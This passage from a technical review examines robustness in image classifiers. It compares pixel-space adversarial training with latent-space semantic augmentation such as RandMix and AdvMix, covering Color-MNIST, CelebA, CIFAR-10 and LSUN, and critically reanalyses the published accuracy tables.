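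They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest image that each class could contain, and picks the closest class. An image from the data is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size ε changes each of these distances by at most ε. With CIFAR-10's separation of 0.212 and ε = 0.031, the distance to the correct class would be at most 0.031 and the distance to any other class at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181, so the prediction would stay the same.

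The distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues is not separated, because normal distributions with different means overlap everywhere. Their limit also applies only if ε is at least 2η, the distance between the two means of each weak feature. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training methods, whose networks did much better on training images than on test images.

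The proof works for any separated distribution, so it is more general than the toy example. Applying it to photographs requires assuming that their distribution is separated, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that close pairs must at least be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also a weak property. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is probably true of almost any two different photographs, including two of the same cat. The measurements show that the balls around images of different classes don't overlap, but not that the classes are easy to classify robustly.

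The classifier in the proof also depends on every image that each class could contain, but a real classifier is trained on only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) addresses this gap with a theorem called "No Free Robustness". The theorem describes a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The paper points out that these two facts do not imply that a learner can also find the robust classifier.

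Suppose, for example, that the sign of one fragile coordinate always gives the label. Thirty robust yes-or-no coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule. A model can learn to use the fragile coordinate from very few examples. The robust coordinates have over a billion combinations, and because the rule is arbitrary, knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of another. This case is also artificial, and photographs are presumably more regular, but it shows that the existence proof of Yang and colleagues doesn't establish how much data robust training needs.

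### When a classifier ignores changes that matter

Half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 0.106, or 27 brightness levels. By the argument above, some classifier could be correct on every CIFAR-10 image and keep its answer under any perturbation of that size. But *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) cites a study in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. The classifier would count as perfectly robust while keeping the original label on images that people see as a different class.

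Yang and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest image of another class in the dataset, whereas Tramèr and colleagues consider the nearest image of any kind that a person would label differently, which can be much closer. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example if the classifier's answer hasn't changed.

The main argument works for any measure of distance. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an image that alters its correct label, and suppose some larger change leaves the label the same. If the training radius is below ε*, the classifier may still fail on the larger, harmless change. If the radius is above ε*, a classifier that is robust throughout the ball must ignore a change that alters the correct label.

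For example, recolouring a red 3 as green changes the image by 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, but the digit is still a 3. Closing its open side with faint strokes of brightness 0.4 may turn it into an 8, although the image changes by only 0.4. Any ε large enough to include the recolouring therefore also includes the strokes.

An ideal replacement for ℓ∞ would be a distance that always places an image closer to images with the same label than to images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with it and one labelled image per class, one could label any new image correctly by picking the nearest. Semantic augmentation can avoid this difficulty only by using some changes that are known to be harmless, such as changes to a digit's colour, rather than trying to cover every harmless change.

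One MNIST classifier had a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy on the test set at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits within that limit to make them look like other digits. The classifier still gave 96% of them their original label, but it agreed with the labels people gave the altered images on only 63%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change of that size alters the correct label.

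Tramèr and colleagues used another toy distribution to explain how a classifier can ignore such changes and still do well on a normal test set. One feature is always 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. A second feature is 1 or −1. It has almost no connection with the label in the world at large, but it agrees with the label perhaps 95% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset.

A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of 95% on this dataset, even at ε = 0.99, because no allowed change can flip the feature's sign. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature flips its sign and the true label, while the classifier's prediction stays the same. The paper suggests that MNIST has a feature like the second one, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so changes of up to 0.4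 hardly affect that number.

Data augmentation fixes this toy case. Randomising the second feature during training makes it useless, so the classifier has to rely on the first. RandMix is based on the same reasoning. In tests on MNIST, adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training helped, but networks trained with large ε still matched human labels less often than an undefended network did.

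It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 examples that Tramèr and colleagues cite involve changes of 25 to 32 levels, three to four times as large. They also mention that a change of 16 levels can make an ImageNet photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. The argument about distances is general, but it doesn't determine the radius at which the problem begins for a given dataset.

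### Variations with only a few dimensions

A semantic variation usually has far fewer parameters than an image has pixel values, which should make it easier for a classifier to resist. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analysed a simplified case. The inputs come from two normal distributions with opposite means, one per label, and the classifier is linear with a weight vector of length 1. The attacker can combine only k fixed patterns, and no value may change by more than ε. They proved that

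error under attack ≤ exp(−(m − a)² / 2σ²)

provided that m is at least a. Here m is the classifier's average margin, σ is the spread of the data, and a is an upper limit on how far the attack can move the score:

a = k · ‖U‖ · (largest overlap between the weights and a pattern) · ε

The matrix U contains the k patterns, and its norm ‖U‖ converts the limit on pixel values into a limit on the attacker's k parameters. Joshi and colleagues emphasised that their bound depends on k, while the bound for pixel attacks depends on d, the number of pixel values.

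That overstates the difference, because ‖U‖ can also grow with √d. Uniform brightening is a single pattern, so k = 1, but for an image of 3,072 values its ‖U‖ is √3,072, or about 55. A variation with one parameter can therefore be strong, depending on how much the classifier relies on it.

For example, if the weights are random and unrelated to brightness, brightening the image by ε typically moves the score by about ε, while the worst perturbation in the ball moves it by about 44ε. If the weights are all equal, the score depends only on brightness, and brightening or darkening the image by ε moves it by 55ε, the most that any perturbation in the ball can.

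The theorem also keeps the pixel limit ε, but real semantic variations can exceed it. In one of Joshi and colleagues' experiments on faces, the changes reached 87% of the range from black to white. Those experiments are consistent with the theory that more parameters make an attack stronger. Varying one attribute, such as age or nose shape, reduced a classifier's accuracy to between 14% and 52%, and varying three at once reduced it to between 1% and 3%. But an attack using a different generator with six attributes only reduced accuracy to 39%, so the number of parameters isn't the only factor.

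A classifier that recognises digits by their colour has the same weakness as the one that judges only brightness. Each relies on a property with very few parameters, and changing that property is enough to make the classifier fail.

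## Evidence from coloured digits, where the irrelevant factor is known

Gowal and colleagues tested whether training could stop a classifier from recognising digits by their colour. They coloured the MNIST digits so that colour predicted the label in the training set but not in the test set, and called the result Color-MNIST. They knew colour was irrelevant to the label because they had added it themselves.

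### The experiment

Gowal and colleagues gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own mean colour. They drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around its digit's mean, with standard deviation σ, and picked the colour of each test image uniformly at random. At σ = 0, every 3 in the training set has the same colour, so a classifier can label every training image correctly from colour alone. As σ grows, the colours of different digits overlap more and colour predicts the label less accurately.

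For each value of σ, they trained a new StyleGAN on the training images only. They then trained a five-layer network for five epochs with each of five methods: nominal training, mixup, pixel-space adversarial training, RandMix and AdvMix.

They noted that their dataset resembles an earlier coloured MNIST by Arjovsky and colleagues, which *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes. In that version, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that judges shape perfectly is right only 75% of the time. Every digit is red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, which makes it a better predictor than shape during training, but it agrees only 10% of the time in the test set.

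Color-MNIST is easier in this respect because shape is enough to classify nearly every digit, so a classifier loses almost nothing by ignoring colour, even on the training set. The dataset also satisfies AdvMix's assumption that colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known. The earlier dataset violates this assumption, because when shape and colour indicate different labels in its 90% training set, colour is right three times out of four.

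### Why small changes of colour help a little

The two latent methods, RandMix and AdvMix, had the highest accuracy at every σ. Pixel-space adversarial training did worse than both, but better than nominal training and mixup. The differences between methods shrank as σ rose. Gowal and colleagues published these accuracies only as a graph and did not state the radius for pixel-space training. It was probably ε = 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which is the radius of the attacks on coloured digits illustrated in their appendix.

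They attributed the gain over nominal training to the slight variations in colour that the ℓ∞ ball allows. With ε = 0.1, the search can move each of a digit's three colour channels by up to 0.1 in either direction. The colours it can reach form a cube with sides of at most 0.2, which covers at most 0.8% of all possible colours.

The main advantage of the latent methods is that they create new combinations of digit and colour, rather than covering more colours. At σ = 0, the StyleGAN's training images contain only ten colours, but RandMix gives each 3, for example, the colours of all the other digits, so colour no longer predicts the label.

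Pixel-space training can remove colour as a cue only for digits that already have similar colours. If the mean colours of 3 and 8 are within 0.2 of each other in every channel, the search can change both to the colour halfway between, so a classifier has to use shape to tell them apart. If 3 is red and 7 is green, no allowed change makes their colours match, so a classifier can keep using colour to separate them.

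Mixup preserves the link between colour and digit. When it blends 70% of a red 3 with 30% of a green 7, it mixes their colours and their labels in the same proportions. A classifier that uses only colour could fit the mixed labels just as well as the original ones, which probably explains why mixup did poorly here.

### Searching against sampling when the generator is biased

In these tests every colour was about equally common in the StyleGAN's training data, so random sampling worked well. Gowal and colleagues then made some colours rare. With σ = 0, they trained one StyleGAN mostly on zeros and ones and another, more biased still, mostly on zeros. The colours of the other digits then seldom appear in a random draw. The accuracies on the test set were:

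| Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Mostly zeros | 97.63% | 98.79% |

AdvMix's lead over RandMix grew from 0.08 to 1.16 percentage points as the bias increased. At the largest bias, AdvMix made about half as many errors, but both methods still did well. Gowal and colleagues attributed the small gap to the colours all containing some red, green and blue, which lets a network learn something about rare colours from common ones.

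To get a stronger effect, they allowed only red, green and blue digits and replaced the network with a linear classifier. This time the biased generators trained on data in which 99% or 99.9% of the digits were red:

| Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

The harm is greater for a linear classifier because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the pixel value that the weight multiplies. A pure red digit has zeros in its green and blue channels, so training on it leaves the weights for those channels unchanged, and the classifier can learn to classify green digits only from green examples.

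If the generator reproduces the proportions in its training data, RandMix at 99.9% red produces only about 60 green or blue digits in each pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images. The score of 53.56% is consistent with so few examples. If the three colours are equally common in the test set and the classifier still gets about 88% of red digits right, it gets only about 36% of green and blue digits right.

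AdvMix's score barely changed across the three generators. Its five random starts can't easily explain this, since at 99.9% red only about 0.5% of images would get at least one green or blue draw. RandMix had about twice that share at 99% red and still scored lower, at 83.18%. The gradient steps therefore probably explain much of AdvMix's stability, by moving red styles towards green and blue. Running AdvMix with its five draws but no gradient steps would test this, but Gowal and colleagues did not report such a run.

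With the unbiased generator, searching lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Gowal and colleagues suggested that adversarial training can be unstable. AdvMix also minimises the loss on the worst colour, while the test measures average accuracy over colours, but with pure colours the same weights minimise both the worst-case and the average loss. A linear classifier has separate weights for each channel and faces the same task in all three, so identical weights in each channel minimise the average loss. These weights give a digit the same loss in every colour, so its worst-case loss equals its average loss. Since the worst case can never be lower than the average, these weights minimise it too. The 3.5 points must therefore come from the training process or from generated images that are not pure red, green or blue.

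Sampling is thus good enough if the generator produces every important variation often. When it didn't, searching beat sampling by 31 points in the most extreme case, which used a linear classifier and one non-red digit in a thousand, and by about one point with a small convolutional network. Neither table includes pixel-space training, so these results can't be used to compare it with either method.

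### What changing only the colour can establish

Apart from being new examples, the test digits differ from the training digits only in colour. When a classifier does much worse on them than the same network trained on less biased colours, it is because the classifier relies on colour. Experiments on photographs rarely allow such a clear conclusion, because lighting, background and pose tend to change together.

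The ranking of the methods is harder to interpret, because RandMix and AdvMix vary exactly the property that changes at test time. Colour also suits StyleGAN unusually well, because the styles at its final resolution control colour separately from shape. This lets the generator make a green 3 even at σ = 0, where it never trained on one. A background or a hairstyle may be harder to separate from the rest of the image. The classifiers were also very small, even for 2019.

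### Later tests with known factors

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, extended this type of experiment to 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models. Four of their six datasets contain images with known factors. In dSprites, for example, the shapes are ellipses, hearts and squares, and the colours are red, green and blue. The researchers made the label correlate with one other factor in training, or made some values of that factor rare or absent. In the test set, all combinations were equally common.

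When the factors were correlated, the best method was CycleGAN, a generative model that learned to change the irrelevant factor and leave the rest of the image alone. This supports the idea behind RandMix, though CycleGAN also needed labels for the irrelevant factor. When some values were rare, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet worked best. Random colour changes, a simple rule-based method, were essential on two of the controlled datasets but reduced accuracy on medical images of cells.

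The results also suggest that models are especially prone to using colour as a shortcut. On dSprites, every method generalised perfectly to shapes absent from training when the task was to name the colour, but not every method generalised perfectly to new colours when the task was to name the shape. The study shares three authors with the AdvMix paper, but its 19 methods included neither AdvMix nor pixel-space adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether searching works better than sampling.

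Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, did study pixel-space training. They began with a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine it, and "spurious" features, which only correlate with the core ones. For a model with weights w, the highest squared error that an attacker can cause on an input is

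(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²

Here ‖w‖ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights if the attack has an ℓ∞ limit, and the ℓ2 norm if it has an ℓ2 limit. If a model has a weight of 1 on a core feature and half of that weight is moved to a spurious feature of the same size, the ℓ2 norm falls from 1 to 0.71, so using the spurious feature weakens an ℓ2 attack. The ℓ1 norm stays at 1, so using the spurious feature does not weaken an ℓ∞ attack.

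That changes if the spurious feature's values are three times as large. A weight of 1/6 then has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 had before, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights falls to 0.67. Accordingly, ℓ∞ training in the simulations increased reliance on spurious features only when those features were larger than the core ones.

In Color-MNIST, colour is not a larger feature than shape if the background is black. Changing a pixel from one colour to another never alters a channel by more than changing it from black to whichever colour is brighter in that channel. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect ℓ∞ training to increase reliance on colour. This fits the result of Gowal and colleagues, although a linear model is only a rough guide to a deep network.

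Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 networks that had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, ten with an ℓ2 limit and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. In one test, they trained a new final layer for each network on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, and left the other layers unchanged. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but in only half of the test images. All ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than a nominally trained network did, but only six of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

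On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy dropped when an object's new background came from a random class instead of its own. The drop was larger than for nominal training in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. Their general conclusion that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on backgrounds is thus well supported for ℓ2 but much less so for ℓ∞. On Waterbirds, only the final layer was trained on data with the artificial correlation, and without any attack, so the test doesn't show what adversarial training on the biased images would do.

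In another experiment, closer to the coloured digits, they tinted CIFAR-10 photographs mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and kept the same correlation in the test set. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a classifier ignores colour, because its robustness can come from an irrelevant tint.

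All these results come from training that chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, found that such training barely helped on four datasets whose test images come from a different setting than the training images. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, against 71.1% for nominal training. They then used one perturbation, with an ℓ2 limit, for all training images from the same setting. On one of the datasets, this method stayed accurate at large perturbation sizes, where training with separate perturbations lost a great deal of accuracy. They suggested that backgrounds and styles have simple patterns that recur across images, and that a shared perturbation can imitate these better than thousands of unrelated ones can. If so, pixel-space training could gain some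 of the benefit of semantic variation without a generative model, though the irrelevant factors in these datasets were not experimentally controlled.

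## Evidence from photographs: accuracy on unmodified test images

The test digits in Color-MNIST had random colours, so a classifier that had learned to ignore colour was certain to benefit. In most photograph datasets, by contrast, the training and test images come from the same collection, so a cue that goes with smiling in the training images, such as warm light, probably goes with smiling in the test images too. Teaching a classifier to ignore that cue might not raise its clean accuracy.

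### Four facial attributes

Gowal and colleagues ran this test on CelebA, a public collection of face photographs with labels for forty attributes, such as whether a person is smiling or wearing a hat. They chose smiling and three unnamed attributes, numbered from easy to hard, and trained their five-layer network for 20 epochs on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its accuracy on the test photographs was:

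| Training method | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 (smiling) | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Pixel-space, ε = 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Pixel-space, ε = 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| mixup | 97.22% | 90.95% | 85.16% | 76.80% |
| Cutout | 96.92% | 90.44% | 84.94% | 76.59% |
| CutMix | 97.18% | 90.88% | 85.67% | 78.50% |
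| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

The AdvMix paper's headline figure is a 21% relative reduction in the error rate of a smile detector. The detector misclassifies 9.78% of the test photographs after nominal training and 7.71% after AdvMix, a drop of 2.07 percentage points. The relative reduction is 30% for attribute 1, 13% for attribute 3 and 6% for attribute 4, so smiling is a fairly typical case.

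The table shows one exception to Gowal and colleagues' statement that pixel-space training consistently lowers clean accuracy. At ε = 4/255, it beat nominal training on smiling by 0.89 points, and only AdvMix did better. Stutz and colleagues suggested that training against pixel noise may prevent overfitting on simple datasets, which would explain an occasional gain. But attribute 1 is easier than smiling, and training at the same radius lowered accuracy on it by more than a point.

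The exception could also be due to chance, since Gowal and colleagues reported no error bars or repeated runs. Stutz and colleagues count about 20,000 test images in CelebA, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the choice of test images alone. AdvMix's gains over nominal training, between 1.1 and 2.1 points, are well above that. RandMix's gain of 0.14 points on smiling is not, and neither is CutMix's lead over AdvMix on attribute 3, which amounts to about four photographs. This estimate leaves out variation from training, such as the random starting weights, which only repeated runs could measure.

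Averaged over the four attributes, RandMix scored 87.0%, about the same as nominal training at 87.1%, while AdvMix scored 88.7%. On faces, then, average accuracy improved only when training searched for bad fine styles instead of drawing fine styles at random, and the search took far more computation per image.

CutMix pastes a patch of one face into another and needs no generative model. Yet it averaged 88.1% accuracy, and its gain over nominal training was about three fifths of AdvMix's.

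AdvMix helps even though the training and test photographs come from the same source. Gowal and colleagues took the results as a sign that the fine styles of CelebA's training and test images differ slightly, but they did not measure such a difference. They found that the nominal smile detector tends to predict "smiling" when skin is brighter and cheeks are rosier, and guessed that it had learned to recognise flash photography, since people tend to smile for a flash. That cue is probably as useful on the test photographs as on the training ones. A simpler explanation is that a network trained for 20 epochs overfits, and AdvMix's varied images make overfitting harder. CutMix's gains fit this explanation better, because pasting patches does not correct a shift in colour or lighting.

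### Small and large training sets

If AdvMix works by reducing overfitting, latent variations should help most when training images are scarce. Yüksel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. They trained it for 200 epochs on either 5% of the training images (2,500) or all 50,000, and always evaluated it on the full test set. Nominal training used the usual random crops and mirror images, except in the first row of the table.

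| Training method | 5% of the images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, no crops or flips | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Nominal | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| Cutout | 66.8% | 96.0% |
| mixup | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| VAE-GAN variations | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| Flow variations, random | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Flow variations, adversarial | 80.4% | 96.6% |
| PGD on pixels, ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | not reported | 86.3% |
| PGD on pixels, ℓ2, ε = 2 | not reported | 75.7% |

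With all the training images, searching the latent space of a normalizing flow raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%, a gain of only 1.4 points, though it removed 29% of the errors. With 5% of the images, it raised accuracy by 16.3 points and removed 45% of the errors.

The improvements of 10–25% in the paper's abstract are relative increases in accuracy (80.4 is 25% more than 64.1), whereas the 21% for AdvMix is a reduction in error. With all the images, the relative increase in accuracy is 1.5%.

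The full-data gain over nominal training looks solid even without repeated runs. Yüksel and colleagues tried nine configurations of latent training, some of which switched to gentler variations partway through, and accuracy ranged from 95.8% to 96.7%. Even the worst beat nominal training by 0.6 points. The lead over other augmentation methods is less certain. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 96% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and Cutout is only 0.6 points behind the adversarial flow. However, the Cutout and mixup results benefited somewhat from tuning on the test images. Yüksel and colleagues tried two learning rates for Cutout and ten combinations of settings for mixup, and reported the best result for each.

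The low-data gain is too large to be due to chance, but extra data might explain it. Yüksel and colleagues did not make clear whether the flow in this experiment was trained on the same 2,500 images as the classifier or on all 50,000. If it was trained on all 50,000, the classifier benefited indirectly from 47,500 images that nominal training never used.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Yüksel and colleagues reused a flow trained on CIFAR-10, so it had learned from different images than the classifiers. They trained the classifiers on 10% of CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 36.4% with nominal training, between 39.7% and 42.3% with four settings of random latent noise, and 45.0% with the adversarial version. They gave no result for the full CIFAR-100 training set, so their results don't show whether the gain would persist there.

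Simpler datasets show the same dependence on the amount of data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, Yüksel and colleagues varied the number of training images from 600 to 50,000 and averaged three runs with different random seeds. Adversarial latent training was more accurate than nominal training at every size, though its advantage shrank as the number of images grew. Random latent noise did about as well as nominal training. On the full MNIST dataset, where nominal training already reaches 99.24%, random latent noise scored 99.28% and adversarial latent training 99.43%.

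Stutz and colleagues had found this pattern earlier, using 250 to 40,000 training images and averaging the results of five networks at each size. They published the accuracies only as graphs. On their FONTS dataset of transformed letters, latent adversarial training improved accuracy considerably, especially with few images. Pixel-space adversarial training lowered accuracy, and in a test with a larger network it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of nominal training.

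### How much of the lead is the baseline's own loss

Latent training can outscore pixel-space training because it raises accuracy or because the baseline lowers it. A third study allows the same comparison on larger photographs. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, used StyleGAN as well, but they started from images it had generated, so they never had to find the code of a photograph. Their search works as follows:

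1. Generate an image and let the classifier label it.
2. Change the style numbers, or the noise inputs that control fine detail, by a small step towards the label that the classifier considers least likely.
3. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Discard the image if this takes more than ten steps, because such images may no longer look realistic.

Poursaeed and colleagues train the classifier on equal numbers of original and altered images. They tested the method on ten scene categories from LSUN, a large collection of photographs. Their network, Inception-v3, is much bigger than the one in the AdvMix experiments. Clean accuracy was 88.9% with nominal training, 89.5% with their method and 81.2% with PGD training on pixels.

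The table below splits each searched latent method's lead into two parts, in percentage points. For faces, the pixel-space baseline uses the better of the two radii, 4/255.

| Dataset | Latent method's lead over pixel-space training | Loss of pixel-space training against nominal | Gain of latent method over nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attribute 1 | 2.22 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| CelebA, smiling | 1.18 | −0.89 (a gain) | 2.07 |
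| CelebA, attribute 3 | 4.22 | 2.09 | 2.13 |
| CelebA, attribute 4 | 2.86 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 10.3 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| LSUN scenes | 8.3 | 7.7 | 0.6 |

Where training with latent variations leads the ℓ∞ baseline by the most, the gap is mostly due to the baseline being less accurate than nominal training. That drop in accuracy accounts for about nine tenths of the gap on CIFAR-10 and LSUN, and about half on three of the four facial attributes. The gain over nominal training varies much less, from 0.6 to 2.1 points across all six tasks. It is also the better measure of what latent variations contribute, because it does not depend on the ε chosen for the baseline.

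Training on adversarial pixel changes does not have to reduce clean accuracy as much as the baseline does. Poursaeed and colleagues also tested AdvProp, a published method that trains on such changes but uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images. It reached 89.4% on clean LSUN scenes, half a point above nominal training and only 0.1 points below their own method. At least on this dataset, AdvProp closed nearly all of the 8.3-point gap between the baseline and their method.

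Training against weaker attacks also lowered accuracy much less. With a limit of 4 (presumably in brightness levels) and at most two steps, pixel-space training gave 88.4% accuracy on LSUN and 95.1% on the gender labels of CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution faces. Nominal training gave 95.7% on CelebA-HQ. With up to five steps, the pixel-space scores were 87.8% and 94.6%. Poursaeed and colleagues included these runs to show that even weak pixel-space training lowers clean accuracy. It did each time, but by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, compared with 7.7 points for their main baseline, for which they stated no radius.

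The training accuracies reported by Yüksel and colleagues may help explain why strong pixel-space training lowers clean accuracy so much. By the end of ℓ∞ PGD training, the network correctly classified only 77.3% of its training images, compared with 86.3% of clean test images, presumably because the training figure counts perturbed images. With adversarial flow variations, training accuracy was 99.9%. The network could thus learn to classify almost every latent variation but still failed on nearly a quarter of the pixel perturbations. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' account, in which noise patterns add a difficult second task to the original one.

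It may also mean that the latent search was weaker, as it took three steps where PGD took ten. When Yüksel and colleagues doubled the size limit of the latent search and used larger steps, training accuracy fell to 89.1%, but test accuracy was still 95.8%, higher than with nominal training. So variations the network could not fully learn did not necessarily lower test accuracy, although no latent setting they tried was as hard to learn as the pixel perturbations.

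### How the gain depends on the generator

Stutz and colleagues' datasets can be roughly ranked by how well a decoder can copy the true variation. On FONTS, which has an exact decoder, latent training helped a great deal, and the benefit remained with a VAE-GAN trained on the same letters. On handwritten characters, the gain from VAE-GANs was smaller but still clear. It was smaller again on Fashion-MNIST, and it also shrank on CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women and the generated faces looked poor.

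A second experiment suggests that this decline did not occur simply because harder datasets leave less room for such methods to help. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the VAE-GANs with a search over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, the gain in accuracy returned on both handwritten characters and Fashion-MNIST, and it was larger than the gain from random transformations of the same kind. The datasets evidently had room for improvement that training with the learned decoders did not achieve.

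On CIFAR-10, training with VAE-GAN variations seemed to reduce accuracy. It was 5.2 points below nominal training with 5% of the images and 1.0 point below with all of them. Yüksel and colleagues wrote that accuracy also falls on CIFAR-100, but they gave figures only for CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to inexact encoding, which leaves the training images slightly wrong even before the search changes them.

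In the main comparison, the flow was trained on cropped and mirrored images, but the VAE-GANs were not. The paper's appendix gives a fairer comparison, which uses 5% of the images and no crops or flips for any method. Accuracy was 49.8% with nominal training, 49.4% with VAE-GAN variations, 54.9% with random flow variations and 58.2% with adversarial flow variations. The 0.4-point difference between nominal training and VAE-GAN variations is within the margin of error for 10,000 test images. The VAE-GAN variations therefore did not improve accuracy, but there is little reason to think that they reduced it.

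It is also unclear whether inexact encoding was the reason. The VAE-GANs compressed each CIFAR-10 image to 25 numbers, using settings that Stutz and colleagues had chosen for faces, whereas the flow kept all 3,072. AdvMix also encodes images inexactly, yet it improved accuracy on all four facial attributes. A moderate reconstruction error must therefore be tolerable if the generator is good enough.

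A decoder can also produce images that no longer match their labels. When Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together, they cut the allowed change to the code from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep each image in its class. The search still crossed into other classes too often, and accuracy on FONTS and handwritten characters fell slightly below that of nominal training. Yüksel and colleagues still got gains on CIFAR-10 with a flow that also has no separate decoder for each class. AdvMix preserves the label by holding the coarse styles fixed.

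Poursaeed and colleagues considered this last precaution unnecessary. They argued that coarse changes leave a label such as gender intact, and reported that coarse and fine changes both help, although they published no separate accuracies for the two. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a small change to the coarse styles can be harmless even when replacing them would turn one person into another. Their search on LSUN takes at most ten steps of 0.004, so each style number can change by at most 0.04, whereas AdvMix replaces the fine styles of a face with completely new ones.

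Poursaeed and colleagues also found that training on images from a generator's latent space can clearly lower accuracy. An earlier method by other researchers searches the latent codes of AC-GAN, a GAN with a built-in classifier, for images that the built-in classifier gets right and the target classifier gets wrong. Training on these images reduced clean accuracy from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 97.8% to 96.4% on SVHN's house numbers and from 98.0% to 96.9% on CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues attributed part of the drop to requiring the two classifiers to disagree, which favours poor images.

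The choice of generator can even matter more than the choice between searching and sampling. On 5% of SVHN, nominal training reached 81.2%, and Yüksel and colleagues got these results with two flows:

| Flow trained on | Random variations | Adversarial variations |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.5% |

Switching flows improved accuracy more than searching did. It added 5.1 points to the random method and 3.6 to the adversarial one, while searching added 2.0 points with the weaker flow and 0.5 with the better one. Surprisingly, the better flow was trained on pictures of animals and vehicles instead of house numbers. Yüksel and colleagues pointed out that a flow can encode and decode unfamiliar images exactly, which may explain why the transfer works, but not why this flow did better than the one trained on house numbers. That result suggests that resemblance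 to the training data is not the only thing that makes a variation useful.

### Photographs from another collection

Poursaeed and colleagues also tested whether the gain carries over to photographs from a different source. They trained a classifier to tell cars from cats on LSUN images and tested it on ImageNet's car and cat classes. Accuracy rose from 91.4% with nominal training to 92.0% with their method.

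On LSUN's own test images, the nominal classifier was 94.2% accurate and the latent-trained one 94.7%. On ImageNet, their accuracy was lower by 2.8 and 2.7 points respectively. The latent-trained classifier was slightly more accurate on both datasets, but its accuracy fell almost as much with the change of source.

Poursaeed and colleagues reported only small improvements in clean accuracy. Accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2% on CelebA-HQ and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. They also adapted the method, with another generator, to labelling every pixel of a scene, where accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.1%, and to locating objects, where the score rose from 39.0% to 40.2%. They gave no error bars, and any one of the changes in classification accuracy could be chance. But all the changes are positive, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set unless they left out unsuccessful runs. A more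 serious doubt is that their classifiers trained on extra images from StyleGAN, and they did not report how much StyleGAN's ordinary images would have helped without any search.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

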